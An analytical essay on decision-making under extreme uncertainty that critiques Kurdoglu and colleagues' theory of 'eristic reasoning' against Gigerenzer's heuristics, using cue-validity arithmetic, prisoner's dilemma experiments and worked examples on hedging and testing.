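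The claim about how people choose rules is harder to test. *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2011), a defence of heuristics in reply to Hilbig and Richter, sets out three minimum criteria for experiments. Researchers should compare rival models, analyse individuals as well as averages, and test whether people change rules to suit the environment. They can meet the third criterion in a laboratory, where they build the environment and know which rule suits it. In the field, they can't judge whether a manager chose well unless they can say beforehand which rule she should use.

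This also limits the usefulness of ecological rationality as advice. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan, in *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, call its study prescriptive because it specifies the conditions in which a heuristic should succeed. But people can follow that prescription only if they can tell whether the conditions hold. Rich and colleagues make the same point about the theory as a whole, since a standard of rationality shouldn't demand what people cannot feasibly achieve. The manager could meet the standard by trial and error if she had plenty of feedback and a short list of rules, but in her first year she could use it only to judge her decisions afterward.

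Before she hires anyone, she can test the two rules on existing salespeople. If the firm has a local distributor with 15 salespeople, she can ask them to take the test and compare their results, recommendations and degrees with their sales. That gives 105 pairs, and the two rules might disagree on about 20 of them. Because the pairs overlap, they give her less evidence than 20 separate hires would. The distributor has also already turned away the applicants it thought weakest, which can make a useful cue look useless. But she would learn in a week what might otherwise take her years, and she would see the sales of both people in every pair. She can't do this if nobody in the country has ever sold anything like the firm's product.

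## Deciding when no cue can be trusted

A manager hiring for a product that is new to the whole country can read applicants' degrees and test scores, but she can't check whether they matter for the job. In *Eristic reasoning*, Kurdoglu, Jekel and Ateş (2023) argue that when information gets scarce enough, heuristics fail too, and people are better off choosing what makes them feel better than looking for an accurate answer.

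They call this condition extreme uncertainty and set three criteria for it:

1. The situation is new to the decision-maker, who has never experienced or explored anything like it.
2. After a thorough search she lacks qualitative information as well as probabilities.
3. She has no cues, or only weak ones that nobody has tested in a similar environment.

Their examples include a patient deciding on a treatment whose risks are completely unknown, people in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, and founders starting a new kind of business. They add wars and stock market shocks, which can make past experience irrelevant. The manager probably isn't such a case, because they name education as a usable cue for hiring in a foreign country.

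Some of the examples don't clearly meet the second criterion either. The patient may know nothing about the drug, but he can ask how the illness usually develops without it, and a founder who knows nothing about the prospects of her own idea can find out how often new businesses fail. Kurdoglu and colleagues themselves cite the high failure rate as a sign that passion drives many founders. Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez (2024), in *Entrepreneurs*, describe founders as people who perceive probabilities without knowing them, which is closer to ambiguity than to having no idea. So extreme uncertainty is probably rarer than the examples suggest, although someone who has to decide tonight may not have time to look for such information.

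### Arguing to win against oneself

The word "eristic" comes from the study of argument. A lawyer argues eristically because she wants her client to win whether or not he is in the right, while a judge should argue heuristically, to find a sound answer. Kurdoglu and colleagues extend this contrast to private reasoning, where eristic reasoning is self-serving inference that seeks comfort or pleasure instead of accuracy. A financial analyst who picks a share because its label contains a lucky number is reasoning eristically, while one who looks at past performance is using a heuristic, even if it turns out to be a poor one.

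An eristic reasoner consults her own feelings, so she needs no information about the world, and her decisions depend heavily on her personality. An anxious person wants relief and avoids risk, while a confident thrill-seeker wants excitement and takes risks. The two could make opposite decisions about the same unknown treatment, and on this account both would have adapted well.

The distinction also leads them to reclassify the biases in Kahneman and Tversky's tradition. They keep availability and anchoring (estimating from a starting figure) as heuristics, since people who use them are still trying to be right. They move overconfidence, wishful thinking, loss aversion and the preference for the status quo to eristic reasoning. Moving the preference for the status quo is doubtful, because someone who knows nothing about the alternatives but has lived safely with her present arrangement has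 a decent reason, unrelated to comfort, to keep it.

### Where the lines cross

Their model adds two gains:

adaptive utility = A(x) + M(x)

Here x is the level of uncertainty, A is the gain from solving the problem accurately, and M is the gain from satisfying an emotional need, such as relief from anxiety. Each way of deciding has its own straight line, and a, b and c mark three levels of uncertainty. Below a, analysis with logic and probability does best, because accurate answers are within reach and there is little anxiety to relieve. Between a and c, heuristics do best, though eristic reasoning is catching up from b onwards. Beyond c, eristic reasoning does best.

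They give no numbers, so the utilities here are invented. For x from 0 to 1, the utility is 1 − 2x for analysis, 0.8 − x for heuristics and 2x − 1 for eristic reasoning.

| Level of uncertainty | Analysis | Heuristics | Eristic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.4** | −0.2 |
| 0.55 | −0.1 | **0.25** | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | **0.6** |

Heuristics overtake analysis at 0.2, and eristic reasoning overtakes heuristics at 0.6. If comfort grows half as fast with uncertainty, so that the last line is x − 1, eristic reasoning overtakes heuristics only at 0.9. If the line is 0.7x − 1, eristic reasoning never overtakes heuristics.

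The argument therefore depends on how steep the comfort line is, and Kurdoglu and colleagues have no data on that. They assumed straight lines for simplicity. Adding A and M also requires deciding how much relief is worth one correct decision, and a patient choosing a drug would answer differently from a gambler choosing a horse. Kurdoglu and colleagues also write at one point that the gains from accuracy fall when uncertainty falls. This is presumably a slip, because it contradicts their figure and the rest of their argument, in which accuracy gets harder as uncertainty grows.

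They offer a statistical reason why the heuristics line slopes down. They accept that ignoring some variables reduces variance, but argue that extreme uncertainty makes bias so large that no reduction in variance can make up for it. They don't derive this, and it isn't obvious, because bias depends on how far a rule is from the true pattern, not on how little anyone knows about that pattern. A simpler argument supports most of their conclusion. The statistical case for simple rules needs comparable past cases, and here there are none, which leaves the rules without support but doesn't make them harmful.

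### Useless cues and reversed cues

Kurdoglu and colleagues write that heuristics become as error-prone as random guesses under extreme uncertainty. In the next sentence, they write that the heuristics' predictions become very misleading. The difference between these claims is central to the argument.

An investor has to choose which of two restaurants will earn more next year. She picks the one with the larger dining room, a rule that in her experience has been right 80% of the time. Then a pandemic starts. If dining rooms stay open half of the year, size may no longer predict earnings, which would give the cue a validity of 0.5. If the authorities close dining rooms and small takeaways prosper, the larger restaurant may earn more only 30% of the time. The table also shows what happens if she counts three independent cues of the same kind.

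| Validity of each cue | Right with one cue | Right when counting three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 22% |

A person who follows a cue with a validity of 0.5 does exactly as well as someone who tosses a coin. The cue harms her only if she trusts it. Suppose she is offered a bet that gains her $10,000 if she picks the right restaurant and loses her $20,000 if she doesn't. Believing that she is right 80% of the time, she expects to gain $4,000 on average and accepts, but her true expected loss is $5,000. Someone who knew that she was guessing would have refused. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who feel knowledgeable will pay a premium to bet on their own judgement rather than on a chance event they think equally likely, so an expert whose field has just changed is especially exposed to such losses.

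If the cue's validity is 0.3, she does worse than a coin flip even if she has little confidence in the cue, and looking up more cues makes her less accurate. A cue that is wrong 70% of the time is still informative, because if she knew it had reversed, she could choose the smaller restaurant and be right 70% of the time. To be badly misled, she must be wrong about which way the cue points, either because she learned it backwards from a few cases or because the world has changed since. The Berlin students who did worse than chance on mammals, highways and fuel use had such false beliefs. Someone who has no idea which way a cue points will be right half the time on average.

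If she isn't sure whether the cue has reversed, she can still work out whether to use it. Say that it either kept its validity of 0.8, with probability q, or dropped to 0.3. She is then right with probability

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

which is better than a coin whenever q is above 0.4. So an untested cue can be worth using even when she thinks it slightly more likely than not that it has reversed, because a cue of 0.8 helps more than one of 0.3 hurts.

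None of this favours eristic reasoning on accuracy. A lucky number is a cue with a validity of 0.5, so it beats a reversed cue but is no more accurate than a coin toss. Unlike a coin toss, it also leaves the person using it feeling sure of the choice. A comforting belief may do worse than a coin toss if somebody else has shaped it. People who sell untested treatments know what desperate patients want to hear, and the least scrupulous seller may well make the most comforting offer.

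### What the prisoner's dilemma shows

The only experiment that Kurdoglu and colleagues analyse in any detail is one on the prisoner's dilemma, which Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, ran three decades earlier. Two players who can't communicate each decide whether to cooperate or compete. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, give the payoffs of one of the games:

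| Your choice | You get, if the other cooperates | You get, if the other competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 75 | 25 |
| Compete | 85 | 30 |

A player who cares only about her own payoff should compete, because she gets more that way whatever the other does. But both players get more if they both cooperate (75 each) than if they both compete (30 each).

Players cooperated 37% of the time when they didn't know the other player's move. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes how, in some games, the experimenters told players the move beforehand, saying that they had been randomly selected for a "bonus group". Players cooperated 3% of the time when told that the other had competed, and 16% when told that the other had cooperated. It is odd that they cooperated more when the other might have competed than when they knew the other had cooperated. Kurdoglu and colleagues suggest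 that some players found the other's move so unpredictable that they gave up on solving the problem and comforted themselves with the wishful assumption that the other would cooperate too. On their account, once players knew the move, they had no anxiety to relieve and went back to solving the problem.

Kurdoglu and colleagues describe the 37% as a share of 444 participants. But Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, report the rates as shares of trials, and each participant played several games under all three conditions. The 444 is therefore most likely the number of games, played by far fewer people. This matters because the comfort explanation is about differences between people. If it is right, the same anxious or hopeful players should have cooperated repeatedly while the rest competed, but an average of 37% is equally compatible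 with everybody cooperating occasionally.

The game also doesn't meet Kurdoglu and colleagues' own definition of extreme uncertainty. Players knew both options, both possible moves and every payoff, and they had met the same kind of game several times. They lacked only one fact, and it made no difference to which choice paid more, so a selfish player could find the better choice without any cue. If the others cooperate 37% of the time, a player with the payoffs above gets 43.5 on average by cooperating and 50.4 by competing, so cooperating because it felt comfortable earned her about 7 less. Kurdoglu and colleagues say that these players *perceived* extreme uncertainty, but nobody measured what the players perceived. The only evidence for that perception is the choice it is supposed to explain.

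Shafir and Tversky instead thought that people facing an unknown often don't work through what they would do in each case. A player who considered both possibilities would usually find that she wanted to compete in either, but with the question open she never gets that far. They also described what they called quasi-magical thinking, which Hammond quotes in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008). People sometimes act as if their choice could influence an outcome, "even though they do not really hold that belief". A player may cooperate as though that would make the other cooperate, while knowing that it can't.

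Tversky and Shafir found a similar pattern with a gamble that offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Most people who knew the result of a first round would play again, whether they had won or lost, but most of those who didn't yet know it declined. In *The disjunction effect in choice under uncertainty* (1992), they report that the inconsistency went away when people were made to notice what they would want in each case. A failure to think ahead explains this better than a need for comfort does, because the reminder shouldn't have satisfied that need. Uncertainty also made gamblers more cautious, whereas it made players of the dilemma more trusting. Eristic reasoning can explain the trust as wishful thinking and the caution as relief from anxiety, but because it can explain either result, it doesn't predict which one will occur.

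Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, comes closest to separating the two explanations. Her players stated what they believed the other player would do instead of learning it from the experimenter. They were still uncertain, so their need for comfort should have been just as strong, yet the effect appeared again. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, list her results beside the original and those of Li and Taplin, Busemeyer and colleagues, and Hristova and Grinberg. The table converts their figures to cooperation rates. For Croson's players, the first two columns refer to what they expected the other player to do.

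| Experiment | Other competes | Other cooperates | Move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 3% | 7% | 12% |

Cooperation is highest in the last column every time, but its lead over the middle column ranges from 2 to 21 points. The lead was largest in the original experiment, on which the comfort explanation rests.

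Other explanations also don't rely on comfort. In the model that Nobandegani and colleagues use, a selfish player imagines just one possible payoff for each option and compares them. She can imagine getting 75 for cooperating and 30 for competing, although no single move by the other player would produce both. The probability that she imagines each of the four possible pairs is proportional to the gap between its payoffs. The gaps are 45 in favour of cooperating and 60, 10 and 5 in favour of competing, so she cooperates in about 45 out of 120 cases, or 37.5%, which is close to the observed 37%. When she knows the other player's move, only one pair is possible, with a gap of 10 or 5 in favour of competing, so she competes. The model therefore can't explain the 16% who cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated.

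Nasu and Maruyama assume instead that players hold mixed expectations about the other's move, and that someone with a mixed expectation may choose differently from someone who is sure of that move. They prove that their model can reproduce any three cooperation rates strictly between 0 and 100%. This means the result doesn't break the laws of probability, although some researchers had thought it did. But the model would have fitted any other result equally well, so the data don't support it over the comfort explanation or the others.

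### Is comfort a reason to act on a belief?

Kurdoglu and colleagues' argument is strongest when a person has no reason at all to think one option better than another. She then loses no accuracy by taking the one she likes, and comfort may get her to act when anxiety would have stopped her. *Unsticking the Rationality Stalemate* (Kurdoglu, Lerner and Ates, 2022) makes this argument about founders and advises investors to leave room for their irrationality. Kurdoglu and colleagues also cite research in which superstitious people performed better because they were less anxious. Lower anxiety can help a golfer, whose result depends on how calmly she putts, but it can't help a patient choosing between two drugs, because his confidence doesn't change what is in them (leaving aside placebo effects).

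In most of these cases, though, she can get the same relief without convincing herself that she chose correctly. If she tosses a coin, she can stop agonizing over the choice and still know that she guessed. She then has more reason to watch for signs that she chose wrong than if she had talked herself into certainty.

Kurdoglu and colleagues also hold that bad results don't make an eristic decision less adaptive, since it never involved calculating results. They treat smoking as a bad eristic decision because a smoker who considered the long-term harm would stop. But someone who took up smoking before anyone had studied its effects had no such information. By their standard he adapted well, since the cigarettes calmed him, even though they damaged his lungs just as much. Gigerenzer's school judges a rule by whether it succeeds in the world. If "adaptive" means only that the person felt better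 at the time, the two sides are judging different things.

Eristic reasoning may comfort the person deciding but harm someone else. Their own examples include a doctor who prescribes a useless drug for fear of a lawsuit and a police officer who, lacking other information, relies on a racial stereotype to decide whether to shoot. They call such cases ethically controversial and say that eristic reasoning doesn't suit principled decisions. This exception is large because doctors, officials and managers make many of their hardest decisions on behalf of others.

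### What is left without cues

Some heuristics, such as dividing money equally, do not use cues to predict which option is better. Kurdoglu and colleagues claim that any heuristic would be highly misleading under extreme uncertainty, but this holds at most for rules that use cues this way. Other rules produce a new cue. *A Contingent Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2024) recommends exploration and simple rules such as "test two, choose one" for some ventures, depending on how novel and uncertain they are and what the founder knows.

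Suppose a founder has $10,000 and two product ideas. One will double whatever she puts into it, the other will lose whatever she puts into it, and she has no idea which is which.

| What she does | Average result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Puts everything into the idea she likes | $10,000 | $0 |
| Puts half into each | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Spends $1,000 testing each, then puts $8,000 into the winner; the test is right 70% of the time | $11,200 | $0 |
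| The same, but the test is right 55% of the time | $8,800 | $0 |

Following her passion is no worse on average than splitting the money, but it ruins her half of the time. The test pays for itself if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. She can't know beforehand how accurate it will be, but she can usually judge whether selling fifty units of each product is likely to be informative.

When someone has to guess repeatedly, how much she stakes each time matters more than what she guesses. If she bets everything three times at even odds, she has a one in eight chance of having any money left. If she instead stakes a fifth of her remaining money each time, she still has 51% of what she started with after losing all three bets, and she may have learned enough from the outcomes to stop guessing.

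Waiting can work for the patient if his illness allows it. Once 300 others like him have taken the new drug and none has died of it, the risk of death is probably below 1%. Copying people with experience is often the quickest solution, and the first criterion for extreme uncertainty allows this, because a situation that is new to one person can be familiar to another. In early 2020, most countries could look at places where Covid had arrived weeks before. But if nobody has any experience, copying spreads the first person's guess. Even if a hundred people make the same choice this way, it still rests on one guess and will feel much safer than it is.

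Gigerenzer's school has not tested its rules in such conditions either. Gigerenzer recommends heuristics for launching products and planning wars, but the contests supporting the cue-based rules all used records in which somebody had already found cues that worked. Kurdoglu and colleagues are right about that gap. They leave future research to test whether people shift from heuristics to eristic reasoning as uncertainty grows. *Decision-making under extreme uncertainty*, a separate paper on new ventures by Kurdoglu, Ates and Lerner (2023), builds on earlier studies and adds no experiment.

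Researchers could easily test the theory directly by letting people choose between two options, lowering the validity of the cues step by step from 0.9 to 0.5, and giving one option an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a lucky number. If the theory is right, people should choose the appealing option more often as the cues weaken, and personality tests taken beforehand should predict who does so. The researchers would also need to let participants decide by tossing a coin. Many might do so, because Heath and Tversky found that people stop preferring their own judgement to a chance event when they don't feel knowledgeable.

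Sometimes none of these options is available. A patient may have to decide within the hour whether to take an untested drug, with only one chance to choose, no way to hedge, and nobody to ask. If he has really found nothing that favours either answer, he can choose the one he will find easier to live with. This choice is no less accurate, as long as he doesn't take the relief he feels as evidence that the drug works.
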